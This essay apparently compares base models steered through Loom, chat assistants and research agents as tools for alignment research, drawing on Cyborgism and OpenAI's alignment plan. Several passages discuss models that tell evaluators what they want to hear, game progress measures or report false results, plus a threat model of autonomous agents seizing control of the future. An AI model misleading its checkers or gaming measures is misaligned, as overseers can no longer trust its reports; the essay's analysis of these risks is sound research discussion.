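# Base models steered by people, chat assistants and autonomous agents as tools for alignment research

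## Base models, assistants and agents: what differs and how they followed one another

Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend, including systems that may one day be more capable than the people overseeing them. Since 2020 some alignment researchers have also tried to speed up their own work with three kinds of language models, which are programs that write text. Developers train a base model only to predict the next piece of text. An assistant, such as ChatGPT, has further training in following instructions, and a person uses it in conversation. A research agent also has that further training, but it can use tools, for example to run code, and it plans and carries out many steps of a project without a person approving each one.

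Around 2022, a small group of researchers expected base models to be the most useful models for alignment research. A person would steer the model by generating many continuations of a text and keeping the good ones. Researchers mostly ended up using chat assistants instead, and later autonomous agents.

### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Given any stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers train it on text that people have written, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For a single token, −log *p* is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01.

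This penalty favours predictions that match how often each continuation occurs. If a certain kind of text continues one way seven times in ten and another way three times in ten, the model scores best by predicting 0.7 and 0.3, and worse by putting all the probability on the more common continuation. A well-trained base model therefore gives some probability to many different continuations of the same text, including rare ones.

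A language model only outputs probabilities for the next token. To generate text, a program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Two runs from the same opening soon diverge because each sampled token changes the text that later predictions are based on. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, based a writing method on this. They described language models as "multiverse generators" because an opening text is the root of a tree of possible documents, and each run follows one path through it.

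Because each draw depends on earlier ones, a base model's mistake becomes part of the text it continues. Texts with one mistake tend to contain others, so the model becomes more likely to make another. *Cyborgism* (2023), by Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus, gives this as one reason why base models lose coherence in long documents.

A user can make the draws more or less random with a setting called temperature, written *T*. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, these become about 78, 20 and 2 percent at *T* = 0.5, and about 47, 33 and 19 percent at *T* = 2. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token. Higher temperatures make the text less predictable and eventually turn it into gibberish.

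### The same question put to each

Take a question that an alignment researcher might well have: why do language models agree with false statements made by the user?

A base model given only a research question continues whatever document the question seems to come from. It may produce another interview question, a forum post complaining about the problem, or a newspaper article. It may also produce an answer, but *Cyborgism* points out that correct answers are only a small fraction of the possible continuations of a document that opens with a question. So a researcher who wants an answer changes the document. She might write the title and abstract of an imaginary paper that has solved the problem, break off at "We found that the effect arises from", and generate ten continuations. Several will be useless, and some will report invented experiments and figures, because papers contain reports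 of experiments. One may contain a hypothesis she had not thought of.

An assistant can respond to the sentence without any special setup. It might give four explanations and offer to suggest experiments. The researcher judges the explanations, decides what to ask next, and runs any experiment herself.

An agent receives the sentence as a task, along with a folder, the ability to run code and access to a few models to test. The agent writes a plan and then a command. A program around the model runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. After a few hundred turns, the agent may have written five hundred false statements, tested three models on them, removed the fifth of the statements it found ambiguous, repeated the test, drawn a graph and written a report, which the researcher reads.

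Base models, chat assistants and autonomous agents all produce one token after another from a set of probabilities. They differ in the training that shaped those probabilities and in how much happens between one human decision and the next.

### From base model to tuned model

Assistants and agents are both tuned models, meaning base models that developers have trained further. Most of this history starts with GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, or weights, which OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Users could set it a task without changing those weights by writing out a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one. But they had to find a text whose natural continuation was what they wanted. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) describes the purpose of tuning as teaching the model to respond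 to a question, so that the user no longer has to devise a prompt that leads to the right type of text.

In the first step, people write instructions together with good responses, and developers continue the same next-token training on these pairs. After enough examples, the most probable continuation of a question is an answer to it.

The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Ouyang and colleagues (2022) applied to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to produce the InstructGPT models. People compare several outputs for the same prompt and mark which they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to reproduce these judgements. In the usual form, it gives each output a score *r*, fitted so that the probability of a person preferring output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores two points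 higher than B, people would choose A about 88 percent of the time. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point. InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3 and differs only in the added training on human data.

That step changes what the probabilities mean. A model trained only to predict text gives a continuation some probability as long as people sometimes write it. After reinforcement learning, that probability also depends on the continuation's score. If the procedure worked perfectly, it would multiply each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescale. With β at 0.5, if an answer scored one point above a rival, its odds against that rival would grow about sevenfold. Raising the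 temperature afterwards does not restore the old odds, because it flattens all differences in probability, including those that existed before reinforcement learning. This mechanism is a reason to test whether reinforcement learning makes the model less useful to researchers.

The most recent step is reinforcement learning on tasks with tools. Developers place the model in a working environment, such as a computer with a code repository, let it take a long series of actions and score the outcome, often automatically, by checking whether the tests pass or the answer is right. People don't have to rate the intermediate steps. Training makes the sequences that led to success more likely, along with habits such as reading an error message before trying again. Much of the persistence of today's agents comes from this kind of training. It is easiest to apply where a program can check whether the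 model succeeded, which isn't possible for a good deal of alignment research.

### The simulator idea

In September 2022 janus, who had been working at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, proposed calling base models simulators. Earlier writers on AI risk had sorted imagined systems into agents, which pursue a goal, genies, which carry out an order and wait for the next one, and oracles, which answer questions. janus argued that a model trained only to predict is none of these, although it can write text in which any of them appears.

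*Cyborgism* defines a simulator as something that predicts how a system's state will evolve, samples from that prediction, updates the state and repeats. For a language model, the state is the text so far. The model continues any text in the manner of whatever process might have written it, such as a mathematician, a teenager or a server keeping its log. janus compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters in its text, the "simulacra", to things that obey those laws. On this view, if a character fails an exam, that doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge to pass it.

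For research, a base model looks like raw material for a person to direct, because its output depends so much on the document it is continuing. A weak answer may reflect that document more than the model. A clumsy question on an amateur forum is likely to get a clumsy reply, and the same question in a better setting may get a better one. Any goals the model shows belong to a character in the text, who disappears when the user changes the text.

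The idea describes next-token prediction without adding any new finding about it. Its users valued it for the expectations it led them to form. It fits tuned models much less well. *Cyborgism* describes ChatGPT as playing one limited character, who tries to answer the user's questions and tends to answer in the same sort of way each time.

### Which model, and who steers

Researchers choose whether to use a base model or a tuned one and, separately, whether a person or the model decides where the work goes next. All four combinations are possible. The example in the top left cell uses Loom, an interface that janus built for exploring branching texts with GPT-3.

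| | A person steers | The model steers |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | A researcher drafts an argument in Loom and picks one of several continuations every few lines | A script has a base model extend the notebook of an imaginary scientist and runs whatever code appears in it |
| **Tuned model** | A researcher questions an assistant and decides after each answer what to ask next | An agent receives a research question, runs the experiments and returns a report |

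The second choice is a matter of degree. A person hardly steers an assistant if they accept every next step it proposes, and someone using an agent regains some control by interrupting it every ten minutes.

The debate of 2022 and early 2023 treated whether to tune a model and who should direct the research as a single choice, so it compared two positions that differed on both. Kees and janus wanted a base model with a person supplying all the direction. OpenAI, in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), wanted models trained on human feedback to take over more and more of the research while people reviewed it. *Cyborgism* argues that the two choices are linked because tuning itself makes a model more goal-directed, so a developer who tunes has already begun to move the steering away from the person. On this view, even a system that only answers questions needs most of the abilities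 that separate a base model from an agent.

In practice, though, the choice between a base model and a tuned one is separate from the choice of who directs the work. A researcher can branch and prune a tuned model's output, and also directs the work in an ordinary chat session with a tuned model. Evidence on one choice therefore settles little about the other. If base models turned out to give more varied ideas, an agent could still run the experiments that test those ideas. If an agent reports a false result, that is a reason to check its work more closely, but not a reason to prefer a base model.

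### The order of events

- May 2020: OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper.
- February 2021: Reynolds and McDonell describe a branching interface for writing with GPT-3. *OpenLoom*, a later standard for such tools, credits their paper with introducing the Loom interface.
- January 2022: OpenAI announces InstructGPT. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports the news in *Fortune* on the 27th, and the paper follows in March.
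- August 2022: OpenAI publishes its plan for alignment research.
- September 2022: janus proposes the simulator idea.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- February 2023: Kees and janus publish *Cyborgism*.
- 2025 and 2026: agents that write and run code come into wide use, and researchers begin to give agents whole experiments.

The expectation that alignment researchers would work by steering base models belonged to one circle, around janus and Conjecture, so this list does not show the whole field changing its mind. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, coined the word "cyborgism", and the post of that name thanks him and Daniel Clothiaux, also at Conjecture, for helping develop its ideas. The post presents its approach as a minority view, complaining that turning GPT into an autonomous research assistant was "generally the only frame considered". janus, who used base models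 almost exclusively, also said that most others who had brought AI into their work used it rather differently.

OpenAI had published the opposite plan about six months earlier. It hoped to "off-load almost all of the cognitive labor required for alignment research" onto trained models, but conceded that existing models were not yet capable enough to serve as research assistants. *Cyborgism* mentions that plan in its introduction and proposes an alternative.

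## The case for base models steered by a person

In *Cyborgism*, Kees and janus assumed that, unless people coordinate to prevent it, one or more powerful autonomous agents will eventually take control of the long-term future away from humanity. They did not claim to have a way to stop this. They wanted to get as much useful thinking as possible out of AI systems before it happened, without bringing it closer. A method for speeding up alignment research therefore had to produce good research and avoid helping anyone build autonomous agents.

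Kees and janus thought automated research assistants did badly on both counts. They wrote that inventors usually start by upgrading something familiar, and that the first cars were carriages with an engine in place of the horse. Researchers who asked which of their tasks a model could take over were likewise putting a model in place of a colleague. Kees and janus proposed reversing the roles. The person would assist the model, treating it as an erratic genius, by keeping it on task and picking out the valuable parts of its output.

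### Four weaknesses that a person can use

*Cyborgism* lists four things that base models do worse than a human researcher: pursuing a goal, staying coherent over a long document, keeping track of their real circumstances, and performing reliably. Kees and janus argue that each weakness becomes an advantage once a person supplies what the model lacks.

A base model doesn't work towards a result. Its text drifts, and a small change to the opening can take it in a completely different direction, so it's a poor choice for anyone who wants to hand over a project. But it will continue any line of thought, whereas a system with its own preferences tends to pull the work back towards them. Suppose a researcher wants to know why language models agree with false statements, and her draft attributes this to the people who rated the model's answers. She can change one sentence so that the draft treats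 this explanation as refuted, and the model will continue from there just as easily.

A base model's trouble with long documents also has a useful side. When the user deletes the earlier text, the model reasons from whatever remains, whereas someone who has spent three months on a hypothesis can't easily forget it and look at the problem afresh.

A base model also has no information about its situation, including today's date, beyond what the text supplies, so it isn't limited to a particular speaker or setting. It can write as a hostile reviewer or as a historian in 2060, and it will work out the consequences of a premise everyone knows is false. Kees and janus found ChatGPT, by contrast, hesitant about unlikely hypotheticals and hard to move out of its helpful character.

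Finally, the quality of a base model's output varies a great deal. Unlike a company with millions of customers, which has to care about the worst answers, a researcher can throw those away and cares more about the best.

A worked example shows when that last argument holds. Suppose two models' answers have normally distributed usefulness scores, one averaging 60 points out of 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the other averaging 50 with a standard deviation of 15. If the researcher takes a single answer, the steadier model is the better choice. If she generates ten from each and keeps the best, she can expect about 68 points from the steadier model and 73 from the more variable one. The more variable model has the higher expected best score when she generates four or more answers from each.

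But that assumes she always recognises the best answer. If her judgement has a correlation of only 0.5 with real usefulness, the expected scores fall to about 64 and 62, and the steadier model scores higher again. Readers often can't tell quickly whether an idea in alignment research is any good, so the value of variety depends heavily on who chooses. Half of Kees and janus's plan in *Cyborgism* was therefore to train alignment researchers until they had a feel for how base models behave. The other half was to build more tools for steering the models.

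They also named advantages that don't depend on turning a weakness into a strength. A base model has been trained on a wider range of text than any person has read, it writes quickly, and tedium doesn't affect it. A user can save a text that led to good results and start from it again next week, which nobody can do with a productive state of mind. They therefore suggested that a model might recognise that a problem someone is stuck on resembles one in another field, or translate a formal argument into plain language for a colleague with a different background.

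### Why they opposed repairing the weaknesses

A developer could try to fix all four problems, but Kees and janus objected that the same problems keep a language model from being a powerful autonomous agent. Someone who gets a model to hold a goal through a long project, keep track of the real world and avoid mistakes has done capabilities research, even if they only wanted help with alignment. Such research directly improves what AI systems can do and brings powerful autonomous agents nearer.

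*Cyborgism* also argues that timing favors learning to use base models now. While their weaknesses remain, models acting as agents are useful only for narrow tasks. By the time agents can transform research, an agent that threatens humanity is probably close, so researchers who wait for good agents would have little time to use them. With base models, they can start immediately and get better as the models do.

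The most important assumption in this case is probably that agents will become very useful and very dangerous at nearly the same time. Kees and janus gave no estimate of the gap. If agents can do valuable research for years before they can threaten anyone, there is much less to lose by waiting for them.

Their other objection to repairs was that tuning narrows a model. Once developers train it to behave in a certain way, they argued, a user can no longer explore everything the base model learned, because every output reflects the preferences and biases of one trained character. They based this on their own use of base and tuned models and did not measure it.

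They also thought that OpenAI was tuning its models for reasons that didn't apply to researchers. A company serving the public has to keep its model on topic, prevent obvious mistakes and avoid headlines about racist output. A researcher working with a base model can easily do all of this herself. One reader replied in the comments that a model which writes "Men are doctors; women are nurses" when nothing in the text calls for it has a faulty picture of the world, which should worry researchers too. On the simulator view, the sentence might only reflect the document's imagined author. The reader still had a point, because a person can easily delete an offensive sentence but may not notice a false assumption underneath a plausible one.

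Kees and janus opposed training that makes a model pursue goals, but they did not reject all further training. They accepted that human feedback remains useful for models that people deal with as agents. Their long-term plans included training models on records of people steering them, and giving each researcher a personal model that fits their way of thinking. They called these plans extremely speculative and warned that careless work on them would become ordinary capabilities research. They had no test for distinguishing training that makes a model pursue goals from training that makes it easier to steer, and they listed a formal account of agency among the things still to be worked out.

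In *Cyborgism*, a "cyborg" is a person and a model working together, with human preferences alone coordinating the thinking, even if the model writes nearly all the words. Calculators similarly let people do thinking they otherwise couldn't, while leaving them to decide what to calculate. The opposite of a cyborg is a genie. Several readers doubted that the person would be the only one steering. The moderator who featured the post on the forum LessWrong liked the proposal because, unlike plans to build an AI that solves alignment, it didn't hide the hard part of the problem.

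### A session in Loom

Loom was the main example of a tool that fits this description. The usual programs for writing with GPT-3 showed one continuation at a time. Gwern pointed out in *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games* that this hides a tree of possible continuations, because a player can erase the last passage and try again but never sees the alternatives side by side. To see them together, Loom's users accept the extra compute needed to generate text that nobody may ever read.

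Suppose the researcher uses Loom on her question about agreement with false statements. A session might go like this.

1. She writes an opening for the model to continue. She chooses a seminar transcript in which two researchers disagree about the cause, and stops just as one of them is about to object.
2. She sets the number of continuations, *N*, to eight, picks a length of about a paragraph and presses a key. The program obtains eight continuations of the same text and attaches each one to the tree as a separate branch.
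3. She reads them. Three restate the question, two wander off the subject and one cites a paper that doesn't exist. Another gives the usual explanation about human raters. In the last, a speaker asks whether models agree more readily with mistakes that are common in their training text.
4. She selects that last continuation. The other seven stay in the tree in case she wants to return to them.
5. She edits it. She deletes two sentences in which the speaker congratulates himself, and adds the words "We could tell these apart by".
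6. She generates eight more continuations from the edited text, and repeats the process a paragraph later.

After an hour she may have a transcript in which the speakers describe an experiment she could run. She hasn't asked the model any questions. She still has to test the idea, since the speakers' results are invented.

The published version of the program has many controls for managing such a tree. socketteer's *loom* lists a view for reading one branch as continuous text and another for exploring the whole tree with a mouse. A user can split a passage in two, merge it with the one before, move it under a different parent or bookmark it. She can attach hidden notes that the model receives but that don't appear in the story. She can also step through "counterfactual tokens", the words the model might have written at a given point, and swap one in. Another mode shows possible continuations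 as blocks, and the user can click a block to zoom in and see what could follow it.

A program can also decide where to branch. Reynolds and McDonell described adaptive branching, which puts forks where the text could plausibly go several ways. After "the United States of", nearly every sample will continue with the same word, so a fork there wastes the reader's time. They developed and tested their interface as a tool for writing fiction. They distinguished steering by selection alone from a two-way method in which the person also writes parts of the text. *Multiverse Writing*, a blog post about their paper, describes the ideal as endless inspiration combined with "executive control over the narrative".

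Success with this method in fiction is weak evidence that it will work for research. If a story takes an unplanned turn, the writer can keep it and adjust the plot. But an error in a technical argument usually makes everything after it worthless, and base models tend to compound their mistakes.

Kees and janus claimed two benefits for Loom. It lets a person cut off a branch as soon as the model makes a mistake or drifts from the subject. It also teaches her how the model behaves, because each set of continuations is a small sample of what the model is likely to write after a given text. They compared prompting a base model to rolling a ball across uneven ground, because the further the ball rolls, the harder it is to predict where it will stop. Someone who has watched thousands of continuations gets better at writing prompts that lead to the text she wants.

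That skill takes time to acquire. One reader of *Cyborgism* tried Loom and found it fun but frustrating. janus replied that the public version was old and hard to use, and that newer versions were proprietary or otherwise unavailable to the public. Kees later worked with Sofia Vanhanen on a different tool. Their 2024 post *Pantheon Interface* describes Loom as centred on the language model, with the human doing most of the adapting. According to the post, Loom users often intervene as little as possible to avoid disturbing the model's natural behaviour. In Pantheon's default set-up, one prompt has a model write a long list of possible responses, and later prompts have it narrow them down. This saves the person effort, but the model does much of the choosing that a Loom user would do.

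Other designers have built interfaces that branch between ideas instead of passages of text. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) describes one that presents a model's answer to an open-ended question as a series of decisions that a person can inspect and change. In a study, 15 participants working on philosophy, poetry and data labelling for AI alignment substantially revised work they had produced with a comparison system. The study is small, and the interface works quite differently from Loom. The result supports the idea that people use alternatives when they can see them, but it doesn't show that a base model is the best source of those alternatives.

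### How much steering a choice carries

janus claimed to be able to steer a text anywhere without writing a word. Information theory puts an upper limit on how much direction a person can give in this way. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among *N* options carries at most log₂ *N* bits. Picking one of eight continuations therefore gives at most 3 bits. A researcher who makes 100 such choices has put at most 300 bits of direction into the document.

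The real figure is usually lower, because people choose in predictable ways. If she takes the first continuation half the time and chooses evenly among the other seven the rest of the time, each choice carries about 2.4 bits, and 100 choices carry about 240 bits.

The person's choices contribute at most 300 bits, which is very little compared with what the model contributes. If each continuation is 100 tokens long, the finished document has 10,000 tokens. If sampling settles an average of 2 bits per token, the model's random draws account for about 20,000 bits.

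A few bits can still have a large effect if the person applies them often. If one paragraph in twenty is good enough to keep, whatever came before, the model alone would write ten good paragraphs in a row about once in ten trillion attempts. A researcher who regenerates each paragraph until it is good would need about 200 paragraphs on average to get ten good ones, and her selection would contribute roughly 43 bits. In practice she might need fewer, because good paragraphs make further good ones more likely.

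The same arithmetic suggests that branching often is better than generating many continuations at one point. One choice among 64 continuations gives 6 bits, but the model has to write 64 passages and the person has to read them. Two successive choices among eight also give 6 bits, with only 16 passages to write and read. This fits janus's habit of branching again within a paragraph.

Selection has limits, though. A person can only choose from what the model has written, and few continuations meet several requirements at once. If one continuation in four is accurate, one in four heads in the right direction and one in four is well written, and these qualities are independent, only one in 64 has all three. janus reported a similar limit in practice, being able to control any feature of the text but only so many at once. A person can get around these limits by typing. A word to which the model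 gave a probability of one in a thousand carries about 10 bits of information, while three choices among eight options carry 9. When janus wrote anything, it was often just half a sentence or a single word.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, uses a looser count. He estimates that a ten-thousand-word story involves about ten thousand choices and a hundred-word prompt about a hundred, so a program that writes the story from the prompt has to make the rest. By that count, a Loom session with a hundred selections roughly doubles the person's share but still leaves nearly all the choices to the model. For Chiang this counts against the result as art, but a researcher may not mind who chose the words if one of the ideas turns out to be right.

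### What janus reported

Most of the evidence for this way of working comes from one person, janus, who described it in an appendix to *Cyborgism*. The appendix is best read as a case report, because it is a detailed account by an unusually committed user and has no comparison group.

janus started in the summer of 2020 with AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that was then the only public way to use GPT-3, and soon spent hours a day on it. For a month or two the results were chaotic, with historical scenes sliding into science fiction and horror. The first output was usually far worse than what the model could produce after several retries, but each retry took 15 seconds and the game kept no alternatives. janus saved other branches in linked documents, then copied them into a tree on a drawing app, and finally built a web program that ran many games in parallel and showed up to a dozen continuations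 at once.

The writing then improved so sharply that janus, who built Loom after getting direct access to GPT-3, almost believed the company had changed the model. The company hadn't, and janus attributed the improvement to being able to choose among more continuations.

The number of continuations varied with the difficulty of the passage. janus wrote that it ranged "from less than 5 on average to upwards of 100 depending on the situation". The largest connected tree of text had about 10,000 pages. Its longest branch had about 300, or about 3 percent of the text, although janus may well have used some of the other branches too.

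janus used base models almost exclusively and gave two reasons. Selection works only when continuations differ from one another, and janus's projects rarely fitted the question-and-answer format that tuned models expect. Even serious ideas went into a story, a comment thread or an instruction manual, which the model then continued.

Several of these projects concerned alignment directly. janus used GPT-3 to look for new concepts and ways of framing the problem, to imagine futures shaped by more powerful models, and to turn outlines into drafts for the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion. janus also used it to simulate alignment researchers criticising an idea and to write imaginary comment sections for unpublished posts. The model was good at producing complicated but fairly coherent proposals in the style of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It became a running joke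 that GPT-3 had already produced any idea a collaborator suggested.

The joke, which janus called basically true, is a reason to take the method seriously, but it's hard to know how much it proves. Someone who reads thousands of pages of varied speculation will find some ideas that a colleague later has independently. In the appendix, janus didn't record how many suggestions were wrong, how long it took to find the good ones, or whether any of them led to a result, all of which one would need to know to judge the method.

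janus was frank about the outcome. GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful to me for doing alignment research", partly because the model was too weak and partly because contributing to alignment research is difficult anyway. It was not quite good enough to be very useful for technical work such as formalising ideas. Even the simulator post, janus's best-known contribution, got little direct help from GPT-3 in the writing. The intensive work had also lasted only about six months. Afterwards janus used the model now and then for brainstorming, and regretted not doing more.

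janus did claim large indirect benefits. The simulator idea itself came out of long, unplanned sessions with the model. janus also understood by 2020 why models reason better when they write out intermediate steps, which the field as a whole didn't recognise until two years later. And someone who spends that long with a model notices odd behaviour that others miss. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) gives an example: characters in GPT-3's stories sometimes came to suspect that a machine was writing them, most often after the model had made a mistake, such as giving a mobile phone to someone in Victorian England. Once that phone is in the text, an ordinary Victorian novel is no longer a likely source for it, and stranger continuations become more probable.

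These benefits are easier to believe than a large gain in research output, because they only require that people learn something from observing models closely. They support having some researchers who know base models very well, but don't show that most alignment researchers should do their daily work this way. janus, however, expected the next generation of models to be significantly more useful for research directly, and expected practice with GPT-3 to carry over to them.

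The method may also be psychologically harmful. A reader who had worked in a similar way described losing the boundary between his own thoughts and the generated text, being hurt by things that characters said, and sleeping badly. He warned that a model that has started on a despairing train of thought will continue it. janus agreed that the risk was real and thought that only psychologically resilient people should work like this. janus also found that seeing several continuations at once helped, because it showed how arbitrary any one of them was.

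### How Kees and janus thought the plan could fail

*Cyborgism* lists three ways the plan might go wrong, the simplest being that it might not help enough to matter. Kees and janus acknowledged that much of their evidence was anecdotal. They expected only limited gains from doing existing kinds of research faster and hoped instead for forms of thinking that neither people nor models could manage alone, but such forms might not exist. Researchers might also build tools that nobody needed unless they stayed in close touch with users. Readers added that a method with a person at every step can go no faster than that person.

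The plan might also lead to the agents it was supposed to avoid. Kees and janus compared Wikipedia with ChatGPT. Wikipedia becomes more useful as it becomes more accurate, without getting any closer to having goals. ChatGPT is more useful in some ways because it does part of the work itself, and most improvements seemed to them to be of this kind. They gave the example of an engineer who wants a missile to hit its target more often. She can refine its shape and the aiming equipment, but wind limits its accuracy until she hands a little of the steering to the missile by installing a computer that corrects its course in flight.

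They expected a similar temptation with their own tools. Once people are steering models successfully, someone will want to record how they do it and train a model to take over. Loom makes this easy because each time a user picks one of eight continuations, the program can store the text so far, all eight options and the user's choice. Developers train reward models on such comparisons, so a tool meant to keep a person in charge would also produce the data for replacing that person.

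Kees and janus worried most that other people would use the methods. If steering a base model helps alignment researchers think, it may help capabilities researchers too. They thought the differences between the two fields offered some protection, because alignment research was more verbal and philosophical, while capabilities research relied more on experiments with quick results. A tool for developing ideas in prose might therefore favour alignment. But they didn't count on this, since capabilities researchers could also gain a lot from thinking more clearly.

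They considered avoiding public demonstrations and making the tools awkward for newcomers. They expected these barriers to be least effective if the methods worked, because more people would then want to use them. Stricter measures included keeping parts of the work secret, limiting access to new tools and, if the risk became too great, shutting the project down. With secrecy, fewer people could have found out whether the method worked for anyone besides janus.

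## The case for models trained to follow instructions, in conversation and as agents

Kees and janus wrote *Cyborgism* as an alternative to OpenAI's plan, which relied on tuned models. People who preferred tuned models wanted different things from them. OpenAI wanted the models to take over the research while people checked the results. The alignment researcher Abram Demski wanted people to keep leading the research, with models trained to be better partners.

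### Handing over the research

Nobody knew a way of aligning AI systems that would keep working however capable they became, and OpenAI thought finding one was probably very difficult. It also expected new alignment problems to appear along the way, some of them unforeseen. So it chose the more limited goal of building a system that does alignment research faster and better than people, and that is aligned well enough for people to use its results.

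Under the plan, developers would train models on human feedback, as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT. They would also train models to help people judge work too long or difficult to judge unaided, and to do alignment research, including research on how to align their successors. A researcher studying why models agree with false statements would then spend less time thinking of hypotheses and more time reading a model's reports and deciding which to believe.

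OpenAI gave several reasons to think this was feasible. A system needs human-level ability only in the relevant areas to match people at alignment research, and OpenAI expected such a system to be easier to align than a general-purpose one. Language models already contain a lot of information about human values from their training text. Much of the research consists of writing and coding, which a model can do without unrestricted access to the internet. OpenAI also pointed out that language models don't pursue goals of their own when they come out of training on text. Kees and janus valued base models for the same reason, but objected that training a model to do research would remove this property.

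OpenAI acknowledged as a limitation of its plan that the least capable model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless it is properly aligned, in which case the plan gives little help. Kees and janus made a similar assumption when they argued that agents would become useful and dangerous at nearly the same time. In 2022 neither side had evidence about how much more capable a dangerous model would be than a useful one, and much of their disagreement comes from different guesses about this.

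Jan Leike, one of the plan's three authors, had described a further risk in March 2022, in a passage quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*. He wrote that a system only slightly different from a useful alignment researcher might speed up AI progress more than alignment. Empirical alignment researchers spend most of their time on the same activities as other machine learning researchers, so by the time a model contributes much to alignment, it may also be automating the rest of the field. Kees and janus had hoped that the wordier, more philosophical side of alignment would give their tools some protection against this, but that protection does not extend to a model that runs experiments.

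One sympathetic commenter on Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment* thought that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as people doing the research themselves. The commenter didn't want to rely on delegation alone and saw many ways for it to fail. But the two efforts also support each other, because people who have done a lot of alignment research are better placed to automate it.

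### Whether research is easier to check than to produce

OpenAI believed that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", and the plan depends on this. Many tasks are easier to check than to do. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but recovering them from the product can take impractically long. A programmer can quickly run a test on code that would have taken her a week to write.

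Some claims in alignment research are easier to check than others. Suppose a model reports that other models agree more readily with mistakes that are common in their training text. A researcher can write a hundred new false statements, half of them common mistakes, and see whether the result holds. If the model instead claims that this agreement is an early form of deception, she can't test the claim until someone has worked out what would count as that, which may be most of the work.

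Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He is most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate through experiments, formal methods or both. A large amount of this research could then help people safely automate the remaining conceptual work. His claim is narrower than OpenAI's and easier to defend, but his approach leaves the conceptual work until last.

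Checking also gets harder if the model has learned to satisfy the person who checks. OpenAI recognised that models trained on human feedback might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. Its main response was recursive reward modelling, in which people train a model on a task they can judge, use it to help them judge a harder task, train another model on those judgements, and so on. In OpenAI's example, someone who hasn't read a book needs many hours to check a summary's accuracy, but she can do it much faster if a model summarises each chapter for her.

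OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries written in answer to a question, and people who saw the criticisms found 50 percent more flaws on average. The improvement held for summaries that people had deliberately made plausible but wrong, which is the more relevant case for anyone worried about a misleading model. But the 50 percent figure doesn't show how many flaws people still missed, since readers who go from finding two flaws in ten to finding three have improved by 50 percent and still miss most of them. Readers can also check a summary against the original text, and they would have nothing comparable for checking a claim about how some future model will behave.

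OpenAI warned that this kind of assistance could amplify subtle biases in the assistant. If the model that wrote a report and the model that criticises it were trained in similar ways, both may miss the same mistake. Critics of the plan added that it needs clear measures of progress on alignment, and that these may fail once a model has a reason to score well on them. OpenAI offered no test of its premise on alignment research. Such tests came only later, with research agents.

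Kees and janus also relied on people being able to recognise good work. Someone choosing among eight continuations in Loom has to recognise the good one, just as someone reviewing an agent's report has to recognise whether it is good. But the Loom user judges one paragraph at a time and has read everything before it, while the reviewer may be judging the outcome of several hundred steps she never saw.

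### What people's preference for InstructGPT showed

OpenAI's best evidence for tuning came from InstructGPT, which Kahn reported it had announced as significant progress on the alignment problem. People preferred the output of an InstructGPT model to that of a base model 100 times its size. The tuning took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3 originally, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback, or roughly a year of full-time work for ten people. OpenAI's paying customers also preferred the tuned models on average.

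This large effect matters to anyone who wants a model to do what they ask. People preferred the results of a modest amount of further training to those of a hundredfold increase in size.

The comparison is much weaker evidence about research. OpenAI noted that most of its customers' tasks weren't very hard for people to supervise, but many tasks in alignment research are hard to supervise. The comparison also measured which outputs people liked, but a researcher needs correct ideas. A reader may well prefer a clear, confident explanation of why models agree with false statements to a rambling one that contains the correct hypothesis. The comparison didn't cover janus's way of working either, in which only the best of many continuations matters.

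Some customers found InstructGPT's responses "significantly less creative" than those of the base models, a difference OpenAI hadn't noticed when it ran the model on public benchmarks. This fits what Kees and janus observed in their own use, although OpenAI didn't say how many customers reported it or what they were writing. InstructGPT still failed to follow some simple instructions and sometimes made false statements.

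### How much faster the work could go

The other attraction of delegation is speed. Several readers of *Cyborgism* argued that a person who has to take part in everything will soon become the bottleneck. They cited Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for the overall speed-up when only part of a process gets faster. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its original time, so the overall speed-up is 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

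If a model takes over half of a project and does that half ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast model couldn't more than double the project's speed, because the person's half would still take as long as before.

| Speed-up of the model's share | Overall, if the model's share is 50% | Overall, if the model's share is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
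| 10 times | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 9.2 times |
| No limit | 2 times | 10 times |

One commenter thought this limit was why agents are more effective than simulators, and would have been very surprised if cyborgism made research even 50 percent faster. Under Amdahl's law, research becomes 50 percent faster if half the work is done three times as fast, or if a third of it is removed. Neither is far-fetched, so the prediction depends less on Amdahl's law than on a low estimate of how much of a researcher's thinking a base model can do.

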